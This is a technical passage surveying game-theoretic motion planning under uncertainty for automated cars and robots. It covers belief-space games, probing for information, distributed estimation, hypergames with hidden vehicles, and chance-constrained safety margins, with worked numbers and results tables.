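The earlier example of two drivers sharing a correction was a small game of this kind, with one linear condition per driver. The belief-space algorithm solves one such game at every backward step. Each row of $\hat{Q}_{aa}$ comes from a different driver's cost, so the solution is an equilibrium rather than the minimum of a shared cost.

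The algorithm then runs the new rules forward, makes a new approximation around the resulting path, and repeats until the path stops changing. Each driver ends up with a feedback rule. Because $\delta b$ includes the covariance, this rule can slow the car when the estimates are more uncertain than planned, even if the estimated positions themselves are as expected.

A quadratic approximation is reliable only close to the path it was computed around. The algorithm therefore adds a positive number $\mu_a$ to the diagonal of $\hat{Q}_{aa}$, which penalises large changes in the actions, and a similar term that penalises large changes in the beliefs. With a single action, a slope of −2 and a curvature of 0.5, the unmodified step would be 4. Setting $\mu_a = 1.5$ reduces it to 1. This regularisation slows the algorithm but keeps it from moving to a path where the approximation is wrong.

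The algorithm finds a local equilibrium, in which no driver can gain by making a small change. As with betaNash, the starting guess can determine which equilibrium it returns.

### The cost of adding cars

Computing time grows linearly with the horizon $l$ but with the seventh power of the number of drivers $N$. If each car has $n$ state variables, the joint covariance matrix has roughly $N^2n^2/2$ distinct entries. Multiplying matrices with that many rows and columns takes on the order of $N^6n^6$ operations, and the algorithm does this for every driver at every step, for a total of $O(l N^7 n^6)$. Doubling the number of cars therefore multiplies the dominant term in the computing time by 128. With four variables per car, a belief, consisting of a mean and a covariance, contains 44 numbers for two cars and 152 for four.

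Vakil and colleagues reduce the computation by letting only part of the belief change within the plan. If the cars' motions and measurements are independent, the covariances between different cars stay at zero, and the planner can omit them without changing the plan. The dominant term in the computation then grows with $N^4$ instead of $N^7$.

They tested this in simulation with four vehicles that had to swap places across a circle. Readings were more precise near the centre, so a vehicle could locate itself better by passing through the middle, but this raised the risk of collision. The table shows averages over 50 trials.

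| Uncertainty included in the plan | Time per iteration | Closest approach to centre | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.185 s | 1.25 m | 10.2 m |
| Only entries that change | 0.057 s | 1.28 m | 10.2 m |
| Only position uncertainty | 0.031 s | 1.41 m | 10.5 m |
| None | 0.023 s | 1.79 m | 11.5 m |

Leaving out the zeros made each iteration about three times as fast. The change from $N^7$ to $N^4$ would suggest a factor of 64 for four vehicles, so other parts of the computation evidently still take much of the time at this size. The planner that ignored uncertainty stayed farthest from the centre, as expected, since going there offered it no benefit.

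The saving is less certain in traffic. Each vehicle in this test measured only its own position, but a road car also measures its distance to others, which makes the errors in their estimated positions correlated. Suppose car A knows its own position to within 1 metre and its gap to car B to within 0.1 metres. Both estimated positions may be a metre off, but in the same direction. A planner that set the covariance between them to zero would calculate a gap error of about 1.4 metres, 14 times the true error.

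Vakil and colleagues also ran the method on two small robots. A motion-capture system located the robots, and the researchers added noise to the measurements and the commands. The robots received new commands about 2.2 times a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover about 9 metres between commands.

### Surveillance, guiding and racing

Schwarting and colleagues applied their planner to three simulated tasks. In active surveillance, the goal is to gain information about another agent, so a planner that ignores $\Sigma$ has nothing to optimise. In the guiding task, one agent guides a blind one. A deterministic game can't represent this either, because it assumes that the blind agent already sees everything.

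Racing gives the clearest measure of the method's value because a race has a winner. *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* compares the full planner with two simpler ones. The full planner won 44 per cent more races than a planner without game theory, and 34 per cent more than one without belief-space planning.

These percentages represent modest advantages. If every race has a winner, a ratio of 1.44 to 1 means winning 59 races out of 100, and 1.33 to 1 means winning 57. Still, the two comparisons suggest that predicting the rival's responses and planning over beliefs each help a car that already does the other.

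The result is harder to apply to ordinary driving. In a race, a car gains when its rival loses, so it benefits from worsening the rival's view. In a merge, both drivers want to avoid a crash, and a driver who sees badly endangers everyone nearby. Win rate is also a poor measure of how often the cars touch.

### What everyone has to know

The method assumes common knowledge, meaning that every driver knows everyone's costs, vehicle dynamics and sensor characteristics, and knows that the others know them too. It also assumes, regarding what Schwarting and colleagues call first-order beliefs, that driver A's belief about driver B is the same as B's belief about itself.

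Together, the assumptions turn a game with hidden information into one where everyone can see the "state", because the state is now a single shared belief. Without them, A would need a belief about B's belief, then a belief about B's belief about A's belief, and so on. Qiu and colleagues point out that maintaining a shared belief generally requires common observations or public signals.

Cars with separate sensors don't share the same estimates. If car A estimates the gap at 22.4 metres and car B estimates it at 20.5, A will predict how B would respond to 22.4, while B responds to 20.5. The drivers' costs aren't necessarily common knowledge either, even if a planner needs them to be. A racing driver's aim is fairly obvious, but a stranger in the next lane may be in a hurry or drowsy.

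Schwarting and colleagues answer that their planner won more races even when the assumptions failed. Vakil and colleagues report a similar result from tests in which every vehicle had a separate planner and independent noise. This setup breaks the first-order assumption, but the planner still worked well, which Vakil and colleagues attribute to the small differences between the vehicles' beliefs.

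This is good evidence that the method tolerates modest disagreement. It does not show how much performance is lost by making the assumption, because the racing comparison was with simpler planners, not one that modelled the rival's separate belief. Small disagreements are also least harmful in open space. In a close merge, a disagreement of a metre could lead each driver to think they are ahead of the other.

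Higher-order beliefs may add little in some games. In *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2025), two players with private, noisy measurements take turns responding to each other's strategies, which produces an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. In extensive numerical experiments, the value of the game settled after a few rounds. However, those games were linear-quadratic and purely competitive, and merging in traffic is neither linear-quadratic nor purely competitive.

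*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that first-order beliefs limit how players can compete over information. For example, a car can't plan to mislead a rival if it models the rival as already sharing its beliefs. Their method tracks many samples of the state together with what each player might have observed, and computes a rule that maps each player's observations to actions. In simulated pursuits, the evader briefly turned to check where the pursuer was before choosing an escape route. The method does not yet run in real time, and the tests did not include road traffic.

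A much simpler approach is to treat visibility as all or nothing. *Game-theoretic Occlusion-Aware Motion Planning* (2023) assumes that drivers see the full state in some regions and cannot see one another in others. They follow feedback rules where they can see one another and fixed action sequences where they can't. For linear-quadratic games, solution time grows no faster than it does with full visibility. The paper reports reliable convergence to approximate equilibria in simulated overtaking and intersection scenarios. The method can represent a blind corner but not a radar whose accuracy falls gradually with distance.

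### When the belief has more than one peak

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it suits uncertainty about the size of a gap but not about whether car B will go first or yield at a merge. Averaging those two options gives a manoeuvre that B does not intend to make.

So, Drews and colleagues (2022), in *MPOGames*, keep a probability for each of several local equilibria. They assume that drivers choose approximately by softmax, so each equilibrium $k$ predicts a distribution of actions for the other driver. Observed actions then change the probabilities:

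$$b_{t+1}(k) \propto \pi_k(a_{-i,t} \mid s_t)\, b_t(k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of the other driver's action under equilibrium $k$. The physical state is fully observed, so this belief covers only which equilibrium the other driver has in mind.

Because solving the resulting POMDP exactly would take too long, So and colleagues use an approximation called QMDP. It computes the cost of each action under every equilibrium, averages these costs using the current probabilities, and picks the action with the lowest average. In effect, QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. The planner can therefore hedge between two possibilities but, like a certainty-equivalent planner, assigns no value to probing.

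Suppose B's acceleration would average −1 m/s² if it meant to yield and +0.5 m/s² if it meant to go first, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² in both cases. If the two intentions start out equally likely, observing −0.3 m/s² raises the probability of yielding to 57 per cent, and then observing −0.1 m/s² lowers it to 35 per cent. Suppose also that A's best response is to accelerate at 1 m/s² when B yields and to brake at 1 m/s² when it doesn't. A planner that acts only on the more likely case then switches from +1 to −1 m/s². A planner that minimises the average cost over both cases, weighted by their probabilities, moves from +0.15 to −0.29 m/s² if the costs are quadratic with equal curvature.

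So and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulated merge. When small disturbances to the other car's controls made its plan unclear, the planner that followed the most probable equilibrium drove jerkily, while MPOGames drove smoothly. A planner that made no inference sometimes crashed because each car expected the other to yield, or stopped because both cars waited.

They then ran merges with one-tenth-scale cars, with ten trials for each pairing they tested. When both cars were set to go first, two of the ten merges succeeded. When both were set to yield, none did, because the cars stopped before the merge point. MPOGames and the planner that followed the most probable equilibrium both succeeded in every trial against all four types of opponent. However, two cars that both followed the most probable equilibrium accelerated and braked in large oscillations, which the researchers attribute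 to the delay between observation and action. The hardware results therefore support the claim that MPOGames gives smoother control than that planner, but not that it succeeds more often.

Ten successes in ten trials are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent. The experiment barely tested perception error, because a motion-capture system located the cars. MPOGames calculates the other car's action from two successive states, which were 0.05 seconds apart in the simulations. If each speed reading had an independent error of 0.1 m/s, the calculated acceleration would be off by about 2.8 m/s², almost twice the difference between yielding and going first in the example above.

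Hedging by holding speed keeps both options open far from the merge, but near the merge point it can leave the two cars side by side, which is the worst outcome whatever B plans to do. The method also needs a list of the possible equilibria in advance. In their work, So and colleagues used two equilibria and left the general search for them to later work.

### Probing on simulated roads

Two planners from 2026 use active information-gathering in road scenarios. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* rewards actions that are expected to lower the entropy of the planner's belief, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible intentions and manoeuvres. A second term steers the car towards motions that should encourage a cooperative response. In simulated merges and unsignalled intersections, the method succeeded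 more often and finished faster than the planners it was compared with.

The entropy formula adds up the uncertainty about how a driver would carry out each intention without weighting it by how likely that intention is. An intention with a probability of 1 per cent and two equally likely ways of carrying it out adds 0.69 to the total, the same as complete uncertainty between two intentions. The car could therefore put effort into finding out how a driver would carry out an intention that the driver almost certainly doesn't have.

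Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, return to normal distributions and a sensor whose noise depends on the relative position of the cars. A single number $\theta$ describes how aggressive the other driver is and affects how that driver responds. The planner tracks $\theta$ along with the physical state in one Kalman filter, and converts its variance $P^\theta$ into a score called clarity:

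$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + P^\theta}$$

A penalty proportional to $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is clarity, encourages the planner to seek informative readings. Each equal gain in information reduces the penalty by less, so the car needs no separate rule for when to stop probing. For example, reducing the variance from 1 to 1/2 raises clarity from 0.50 to 0.67, but the same amount of additional information then reduces the variance to 1/3 and raises clarity only to 0.75. Clarity also sets the size of a safety margin, which is larger when clarity is low.

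Wang and colleagues tested the planner against four other methods in 500 simulated merges and 500 intersection crossings. It had the highest success rate in both, at 94.6 per cent in the merges and 93.2 per cent in the crossings. However, it was only slightly safer than the best alternative. In the merges, it crashed six times (1.2 per cent) and the alternative crashed seven times (1.4 per cent), but the alternative finished about half a second sooner on average.

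A comparison with reduced versions of the same planner better shows the value of keeping the variance. It covered 2,880 runs with different levels of sensor noise and driver aggressiveness.

| Version | Collisions | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimate as the truth | 5.6% | 78.4% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 0.5% | 86.7% | 7.9 s |
| Probing without the adaptive margin | 2.1% | 88.2% | 6.2 s |
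| Full planner | 0.9% | 92.9% | 5.6 s |

The version that treated its estimate as the truth was the fastest and crashed about six times as often as the full planner. A fixed margin prevented the most collisions but made the car slow. Probing combined with an adaptive margin recovered most of the lost time but had slightly more crashes than the fixed margin.

These tests involve two vehicles, and the aggressiveness of the other driver, B, never changes during an encounter. B also doesn't plan. A response model with parameter $\theta$ replaces the equilibrium, so the planner can learn how B reacts but can't represent B probing A in return.

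## What happens when each driver has a different picture of the road?

Suppose car A follows car B, both drivers want a gap of 20 metres, and each closes half of the excess they perceive, A by speeding up and B by slowing down. A estimates the gap at 22.4 metres, so A closes 1.2 metres and expects B to do the same. But B estimates the gap at 20.5 metres and closes only 0.25 metres. A's prediction is off by 0.95 metres, even though A knows B's decision rule exactly. A planner that assumes one shared belief, like the belief-space planner of Schwarting and colleagues, does not account for this error.

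Qiu and colleagues, who study groups of robots, put the mistake into the equations. Each robot takes its own noisy readings, runs its own filter, and never learns the others' readings, estimates or exact actions. Everything else is common knowledge, including the costs, the noise levels and the decision rules. Robot $i$ acts on its own estimate of the joint state:

$$a_i^* = -G_i\,\hat{s}_i - c_i$$

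Here $G_i$ is the robot's gain and $c_i$ is a constant. Mathematicians call a rule of this form affine.

To predict the next state, robot $i$ needs the others' actions too. It doesn't know robot $j$'s estimate, so it puts its own in its place. The action it imputes to $j$ is $-G_j\hat{s}_i - c_j$, while the action that $j$ really chooses is $-G_j\hat{s}_j - c_j$. Writing $\varepsilon_i$ for robot $i$'s perception error, the difference between the real action and the imputed one is

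$$G_j(\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j)$$

The true state cancels, so the mismatch depends only on the difference between the two drivers' errors. Two drivers who both overestimate the gap by a metre predict each other perfectly. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.57 metres. With a gain of 0.5, the mismatch has a standard deviation of 0.28 metres.

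Qiu and colleagues describe the substitution as an approximation, and it is off even on average. In the earlier Kalman filter example, A's filter predicted 20 metres, the radar read 23, and the new estimate was 22.4. Suppose B starts from the same prediction and has an equally good radar. A should expect B's radar to read 22.4 on average, but B's filter would then combine that reading with the prediction of 20 to give 21.9. B will therefore tend to close a little less of the gap than A's estimate suggests.

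### One driver's error in another driver's estimate

The joint state changes according to $s_{t+1} = \Phi s_t + \sum_j \Psi_j a_{j,t}^* + w_t$, where $\Phi$ and $\Psi_j$ describe the motion and $w_t$ is process noise. Before its next reading, robot $i$ has the error

$$\varepsilon_{i,t+1}^- = \Phi\,\varepsilon_{i,t} + \sum_{j\neq i}\Psi_j G_j(\varepsilon_{j,t}-\varepsilon_{i,t}) - w_t$$

The reading then corrects part of it:

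$$\varepsilon_{i,t+1} = (I - K_iC_i)\,\varepsilon_{i,t+1}^- + K_i n_i$$

where $K_i$ is the Kalman gain, $C_i$ describes what the sensor measures and $n_i$ is the sensor noise. (Qiu and colleagues define the error with the opposite sign.)

In the two-car example, with both gains at 0.5 and no process noise, the first equation becomes

$$\varepsilon_A^- = 0.5\,\varepsilon_A + 0.5\,\varepsilon_B$$

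If the two errors each have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, A's next error has a standard deviation of 0.28 metres. The disagreement helps here because the two errors partly cancel.

Now suppose B's error has a standard deviation of 1.2 metres. A's next error rises to 0.63 metres, although A's sensor is as good as before and B has sent A nothing. This happens because B's misjudgement affected how B's car moved, and A's prediction did not allow for that. A filter that assumed a shared belief would still put A's error at 0.4 metres. If A's radar has a variance of 0.25, that filter would give the next reading a weight of 0.39 instead of the correct 0.62.

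The drivers' errors also stop being independent. In this example, both predict a gap of exactly 20 metres for the next step, so they make the same error.

### Why the rule and the filter need each other

With only one driver, the driver's action cancels out of its own estimation error, so engineers can design the filter and the controller separately. With two drivers who have different information, A's action still cancels out of A's error, but B's doesn't, because A doesn't know it. A's error therefore depends on B's gain. If B has the poor sensor, lowering B's gain from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the variance of A's next error from 0.40 to 0.14. The best filter depends on the gains, and the best gains depend in turn on the errors that remain after filtering.

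Qiu and colleagues handle this by stacking the true state and every robot's error into one long vector. For three vehicles with four variables each, the joint state has 12 entries and the stacked vector has 48. Each robot's expected cost is a quadratic function of that vector.

The algorithm starts with the gains for a game without noise. It runs forward in time to compute the mean and covariance of the stacked vector at every step, then works backward from the last step, solving one set of linear equations per step for all the robots' gains. It repeats these two passes until the gains stop changing. It then runs forward again to compute Kalman gains for the new decision rules, and repeats the whole cycle. It needs both forward and backward passes because errors accumulate over time, while how good an action is depends on what comes after it. For nonlinear dynamics, an outer loop approximates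 the game around the current path, as in belief-space planning.

Online, each robot still predicts as if everyone shared its estimate. But the calculation that sets the gains includes the resulting mistakes, so the robots' behaviour allows for them.

The solution is a local equilibrium among affine rules if the costs also satisfy a curvature condition. A robot might still gain from a large change of strategy or from a rule that isn't affine. The restriction to affine rules can matter even when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise normal. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published an example of this kind in which two controllers share a goal but have different information, and a nonlinear rule outperforms every affine one.

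### Tests on robots

The baseline in Qiu and colleagues' experiments combines the gains for a noise-free game with the best filters for those gains, as in their earlier paper, *Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Games with Distributed Sparse Estimation* (Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026). Because both methods filter their readings, the comparison isolates the benefit of accounting for estimation errors when choosing the gains.

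The simulations covered ground robots holding a formation, ground robots on crossing paths, three drones flying in a rotating triangle, and two robot arms turning a rod together, with 100 trials for each. The new method had the lower average cost in every task at every noise level, and in most tasks the difference grew with the noise. At best, it reduced the average cost by 40.0 per cent and improved the task measure (tracking error or smallest separation) by 52.7 per cent.

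They also ran two wheeled robots on crossing paths. The cost fell from 1.239 to 0.409, and the smallest distance between the robots rose from 0.29 to 0.89 metres. The researchers located the robots with a motion-capture system and added noise to its output, so the demonstration tested the method on physical robots but not with real sensors. They don't say how many runs these figures represent.

A further set of simulations reduced the number of readings. The filter puts a penalty on each robot's observation of each other robot, and the penalty is smaller where the gain is larger:

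$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{L_1}{\lVert G_{ij}\rVert + L_2}$$

$G_{ij}$ is the part of robot $i$'s gain that responds to robot $j$. With the settings for crossing paths ($L_1 = 0.1$ and $L_2 = 2$), the penalty is 0.05 if $i$ ignores $j$ and 0.025 if $G_{ij}$ has size 2. The filter drops an observation if the penalty reduces its weight to less than a fifth of the normal Kalman weight, and otherwise restores the full weight.

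The table compares this adaptive penalty with a fixed one. Costs are comparable only within a task.

| Task | Penalty | Readings used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground formation | None | 100% | 2.129 |
| Ground formation | Adaptive | 64.0% | 2.185 |
| Crossing paths | Fixed | 18.6% | 0.657 |
| Crossing paths | Adaptive | 18.6% | 0.592 |
| Robot arms | Fixed | 34.9% | 4.585 |
| Robot arms | Adaptive | 31.2% | 2.032 |

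The largest reduction in readings they highlight is 79.2 per cent, which raised the robots' expected cost by 4.2 per cent. That increase was calculated from the formula for expected cost, with the gains left as they were for full sensing, not measured in simulated runs.

None of these tests involved road traffic, where the method would be harder to apply. The robots receive one another's decision rules before they set off. Cars from one fleet could share their rules this way, but unrelated cars meeting at a junction can't. Each round of the inner loop also takes 0.3 to 7.3 seconds on a 16-core workstation, which is too slow for a car to redo the computation for each new group of vehicles it meets.

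### When a vehicle is missing from the picture

If a lorry hides B from A, A is playing a game with one player too few, and no value of $\varepsilon_A$ describes that. Hypergames, which Peter Bennett introduced in 1977, let each player play a different game. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define one as

$$H = (N, \{G_i\}_{i\in N}), \qquad G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i)$$

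In this definition, $N$ is the real set of players and $G_i$ is now the game as player $i$ perceives it, with its own list of players $N_i$, possible actions $A_i$ and preferences $R_i$. If player $i$ misses a vehicle, $N_i$ omits it.

In a level-0 hypergame, all players see the same game. At level 1, they see different games and don't realise it. At level 2, at least one player knows that the others may see a different game.

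An equilibrium is harder to interpret in this setting. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) distinguishes a strong version, in which the combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium in every player's own game, from a weak version, in which each player's action only has to belong to some equilibrium of that player's game. In the merging table from the first section, A keeping its speed belongs to one equilibrium and B merging in front belongs to the other, so the two actions together meet the weak definition even though they cause a collision.

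*I Know You Can't See Me* (Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) uses hypergames to test driving planners when one vehicle hides another. At level 0 in its model, all drivers see everyone, as if vehicles were transparent. At level 1, drivers ignore whatever may be behind an obstruction. At level 2, one vehicle, such as the automated car under test, knows who can't see whom.

Knowing what another driver can see can reverse an automated car's decision. Suppose the automated car is driving straight through a junction with right of way, and an oncoming car wants to turn left across its path. In the full game, which includes both cars, the other driver waits. But if a van blocks that driver's view of the automated car, the automated car should predict the driver's move by solving a game that leaves itself out. In that game the driver has no reason to wait, so the automated car should slow down.

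Kahn and colleagues measure the danger by comparing two simulated outcomes:

$$\text{risk} = S(\text{all play the full game}) - S(\text{each plays the game they see})$$

$S$ is the smallest distance between vehicles. If two vehicles would pass 6 metres apart with full visibility but touch without it, the risk is 6 metres. If an obstruction changes nobody's action, the risk is zero.

They used recordings of more than 3,500 vehicles at a busy Canadian junction. They inserted an extra vehicle at many positions, traced lines of sight to check whether it hid other vehicles from any driver, and solved each driver's game without the vehicles that driver couldn't see. They discarded cases where the view cleared immediately and an emergency manoeuvre prevented the crash.

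| | Recorded traffic | With inserted vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a hidden vehicle | 1,534 | 105,914 |
| Collisions | 2 | 80 |

The number of collisions rose fortyfold, but the number of scenes rose almost seventyfold. The added scenes were therefore no more dangerous on average than the recorded ones, and there were more collisions only because there were many more scenes. The 80 collisions are useful as test cases, but they don't show how often such crashes happen.

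In 69 of the 80 collisions, a car followed another vehicle into a left turn without seeing the oncoming traffic hidden behind that vehicle. On average, the two drivers could see each other for 1.65 seconds before impact. Kahn and colleagues put the average driver's reaction time at 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, which leaves at most 0.35 seconds for braking. Braking for 0.35 seconds on dry asphalt would reduce a car's speed by about 2.4 m/s.

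The simulated drivers behave as if hidden areas were empty. Many real drivers would hesitate before turning when their view is blocked, so a planner may do better in real traffic than in this test. It could also do worse, because the method assumes every driver notices every vehicle with a clear enough line of sight.

A planner can also prepare for the worst case in a hidden area. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models the hidden road user as an opponent that tries to cause a collision. The planner is less cautious than this assumption suggests, because it accounts for the car's ability to react once the other road user comes into view.

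Drivers who see the same vehicles may still play different games because they misjudge one another's aims. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models one human driver among connected automated cars. The human recognises only broad styles, such as "aggressive" or "cautious", and responds to each car as if it had the typical cost weights of its style, not its true weights. The automated cars know that the human does this.

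Chen and colleagues prove that if the automated cars know the human's weights exactly, the human could lower their cost by at most $L\epsilon_c$ by changing plan. Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest difference between a car's true weights and the typical ones, and $L$ is a constant. A human who ignores reductions of that size will stick to the plan. This is reassuring for small misjudgements, but the proof leaves $L$ unspecified. The cost covers only effort and departures from the desired path, and collision avoidance is a separate constraint, so $L\epsilon_c$ does not measure safety.

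### Other drivers' behaviour as evidence

When the car in the next lane brakes for no visible reason, a careful driver slows down too, because the other driver may have seen a pedestrian.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that a human driver $j$ chooses by softmax, with costs in place of utilities. The automated car can then update its belief about the state from $j$'s action:

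$$b(s \mid a_j) \propto b(s)\,P(a_j \mid s), \qquad P(a_j \mid s) \propto e^{-Q_j(s,\,a_j)}$$

$Q_j$ is the lowest total cost that driver $j$ can expect after taking action $a_j$ in state $s$.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a pedestrian is crossing in front of the next car, where the automated car can't see. The other driver has a 90 per cent chance of braking if someone is there and a 10 per cent chance if not. Seeing that car brake raises the probability of a pedestrian to 32 per cent, and seeing it carry on lowers it to 0.6 per cent.

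This makes the automated car bolder as well as more careful. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, parked vehicles block the view of a car waiting to turn right. Other cars keep turning left across the hidden lane, which suggests it is clear, so the waiting car may be able to go.

If the other driver may have missed the pedestrian, carrying on becomes much weaker evidence that the road is clear, while braking still gives nearly the same warning. In the pedestrian example, suppose the other driver has a 30 per cent chance of not having noticed the pedestrian, and in that case brakes with a probability of only 0.1. Braking then implies a 26 per cent chance of a pedestrian instead of 32. If the car carries on, the chance is 2.0 per cent, more than three times as high as before. Sun and colleagues assume that the human's perception is correct, both in their update and when they learn the cost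 functions from recorded driving.

A planner can also go wrong by treating drivers' reactions as independent when they share one piece of evidence. If two cars brake independently, the probability that a pedestrian is present rises to 81 per cent, but if the second brakes only because the first did, it should stay at 32 per cent. Sun and colleagues tested their planner in simulation on one scenario with a blocked view, which is too little to show how often such mistakes would occur.

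Other researchers learn the link between behaviour and hidden objects from data. *People as Sensors* (2017) used a driver's actions to fill in a map of the area ahead of that driver. In *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to several drivers. They trained a neural network on recordings from a real junction without signals. The network takes one second of a driver's movement and produces possible maps of the 20 by 30 metres ahead, each with a probability. A second step combines the maps from all visible drivers.

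Keeping several maps matters because some behaviour is ambiguous. A car that slows down probably has something in front of it, but one moving at constant speed may be on an empty road or in flowing traffic. For one such driver, the network assigned almost equal probability to the two possibilities.

The combined method labelled 72.2 per cent of the hidden cells correctly, compared with 68.2 per cent for the 2017 approach. Most of those cells are empty, however, and accuracy on the occupied ones fell from 83.4 to 66.0 per cent. A planner that used only the most probable map would therefore miss more hidden vehicles than before, though it would also brake less often for vehicles that aren't there. Using the best of the three most probable maps raises accuracy on occupied cells to 74.6 per cent, but a car on the road has no way to determine which of the three is best.

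A map of occupied cells doesn't show where a hidden vehicle is going. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) still describes the precise prediction of hidden road users' paths as a significant challenge for learned methods.

*Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations* (Qiu and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) treats the problem as an inverse game. The method works like that of Peters and colleagues, but the game includes players who are never observed. If a visible car slows down, a hidden car crossing its path may explain the movement better than any choice of weights in a game without the hidden car.

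Their planner then prepares for both possibilities, that hidden vehicles exist ($\theta_1$) or don't ($\theta_2$):

$$\min \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,J_\theta \qquad \text{with } a_{\theta_1,t} = a_{\theta_2,t} \text{ for } t < t_b$$

The car must follow a single plan until $t_b$, the predicted time at which the view clears. After that, the plan has two branches. MPOGames instead assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next step, which can make a car brake too late if the view will stay blocked for another second.

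In one simulation, a car approaches a junction where a neighbouring car blocks its view and slows for crossing traffic. With a planner that estimated the positions of the hidden vehicles, the car's closest approach to them was typically 4.7 metres, compared with 3.7 metres for a planner that ignored them until they appeared. The position estimates were typically off by 0.8 metres.

In a separate test without sensor noise, changing the probability $b(\theta_1)$ had no significant effect on the distances, but a later $t_b$ made the agents keep farther apart. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from caution while the view is blocked, and less from an accurate probability that someone is there.

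The inference also depends on what the neighbouring driver can see. In the simulated junction, that driver sees the crossing vehicles and responds to them. A driver following a van into a left turn, as in most of the collisions Kahn and colleagues studied, may not slow down, because the van can hide other vehicles from view. The method would then wrongly infer that the road is empty.

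## How does a planner keep a safe margin when errors do not average out?

A planner that optimises average performance may accept a small chance of a crash in exchange for a slightly quicker trip otherwise. To prevent this, designers make the car keep more distance than it would need with perfect perception and brakes. They can calculate the extra distance from the probability of each error, from the largest error they consider possible, or from a rule about how hard cars can brake.

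### Limiting the probability of getting too close

Suppose car A must stay at least $d_{\min}$ metres from car B. A's filter estimates the gap as $\hat d$, and the true gap $d$ differs from it by a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A chance constraint requires the true gap to be long enough with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$:

$$P(d \ge d_{\min}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat d - d_{\min}}{\sigma}\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

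Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. Solving for $\hat d$ gives

$$\hat d \ge d_{\min} + z\sigma, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ metres and a risk of 0.1 per cent, $z$ is 3.09 and the margin is 1.55 metres.

This limits the risk at a single moment, but the blocked-lane plan has 40 steps. If the errors at those steps were independent, a risk of 0.1 per cent at each step would amount to 3.9 per cent over the whole plan. To keep the total within 0.1 per cent, the planner can allow each step a fortieth of that, or 0.0025 per cent. The chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the chances for each step, so the total stays within the limit however the errors are related. The lower risk per step raises $z$ to about 4.06 and the margin to 2.03 metres. If the same error lasted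 through the whole plan, the original 1.55 metres would be enough.

The margin for a later moment must also cover execution error. Suppose A's acceleration error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². If the error is independent at each 0.2-second step, it adds a position error of 0.27 metres after three seconds. The combined standard deviation is 0.57 metres, and the margin for a 0.1 per cent risk is 1.75 metres. If the acceleration error instead stays constant throughout, as it might on a hill, the position error is 0.9 metres and the margin rises to 3.18 metres.

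### Chance constraints in a game

With the belief-space planner of Schwarting and colleagues, a designer has to choose by hand how heavily to penalise likely violations of a safety constraint. Zhong, Shimizu and Chen (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Iterative Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, replaced this choice with a required probability. Their method, CCILQGames, approximates each constraint by a straight line near the planned path and applies the margin $z\sigma$, with

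$$\sigma = \sqrt{G\,\Sigma\,G^\top}$$

where $G$ contains the slopes of the constraint and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the estimated state. An inner loop solves the game with penalties for violations. An outer loop then finds the constraints that the solution still violates, raises their penalties and runs the inner loop again.

The method assumes that all cars receive the same noisy reading and know one another's past actions, so they all have the same estimate. Zhong and colleagues prove that separation then holds for a linear-quadratic game, so the cars can solve the game as if there were no noise and apply the resulting strategies to their shared estimate.

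They tested the method in a simulated merge, a three-car intersection and a roundabout. Cars had to stay 3 metres apart, errors in position readings had a standard deviation of about 0.8 metres, and each constraint had to hold at each step with 95 per cent probability. The table shows how often every constraint held throughout a run, both for this method and for their own implementation of the belief-space planner at two penalty weights. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

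| | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCILQGames | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| Penalty weight 400 | 35% | 65% | 32% |

The heavy penalty did better at the intersection, but in the resulting plan only one of the three cars got across and the others turned back.

The success rate is about 50 per cent partly because the 95 per cent target applies to each constraint separately. Twenty independent constraints that each hold 95 per cent of the time would all hold in only 36 per cent of runs. However, some individual constraints also missed their target, failing in as many as 18 of 100 runs when the target allowed 5. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their linear approximations rule out a strict guarantee.

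Another likely cause is that the margin covers the error in the estimate but not the noise that moves the estimate off the planned path. In the earlier Kalman filter example, a plan made before the radar reading arrives needs a margin based on a standard deviation of 2 metres, not the 0.9 metres that remains after the reading.

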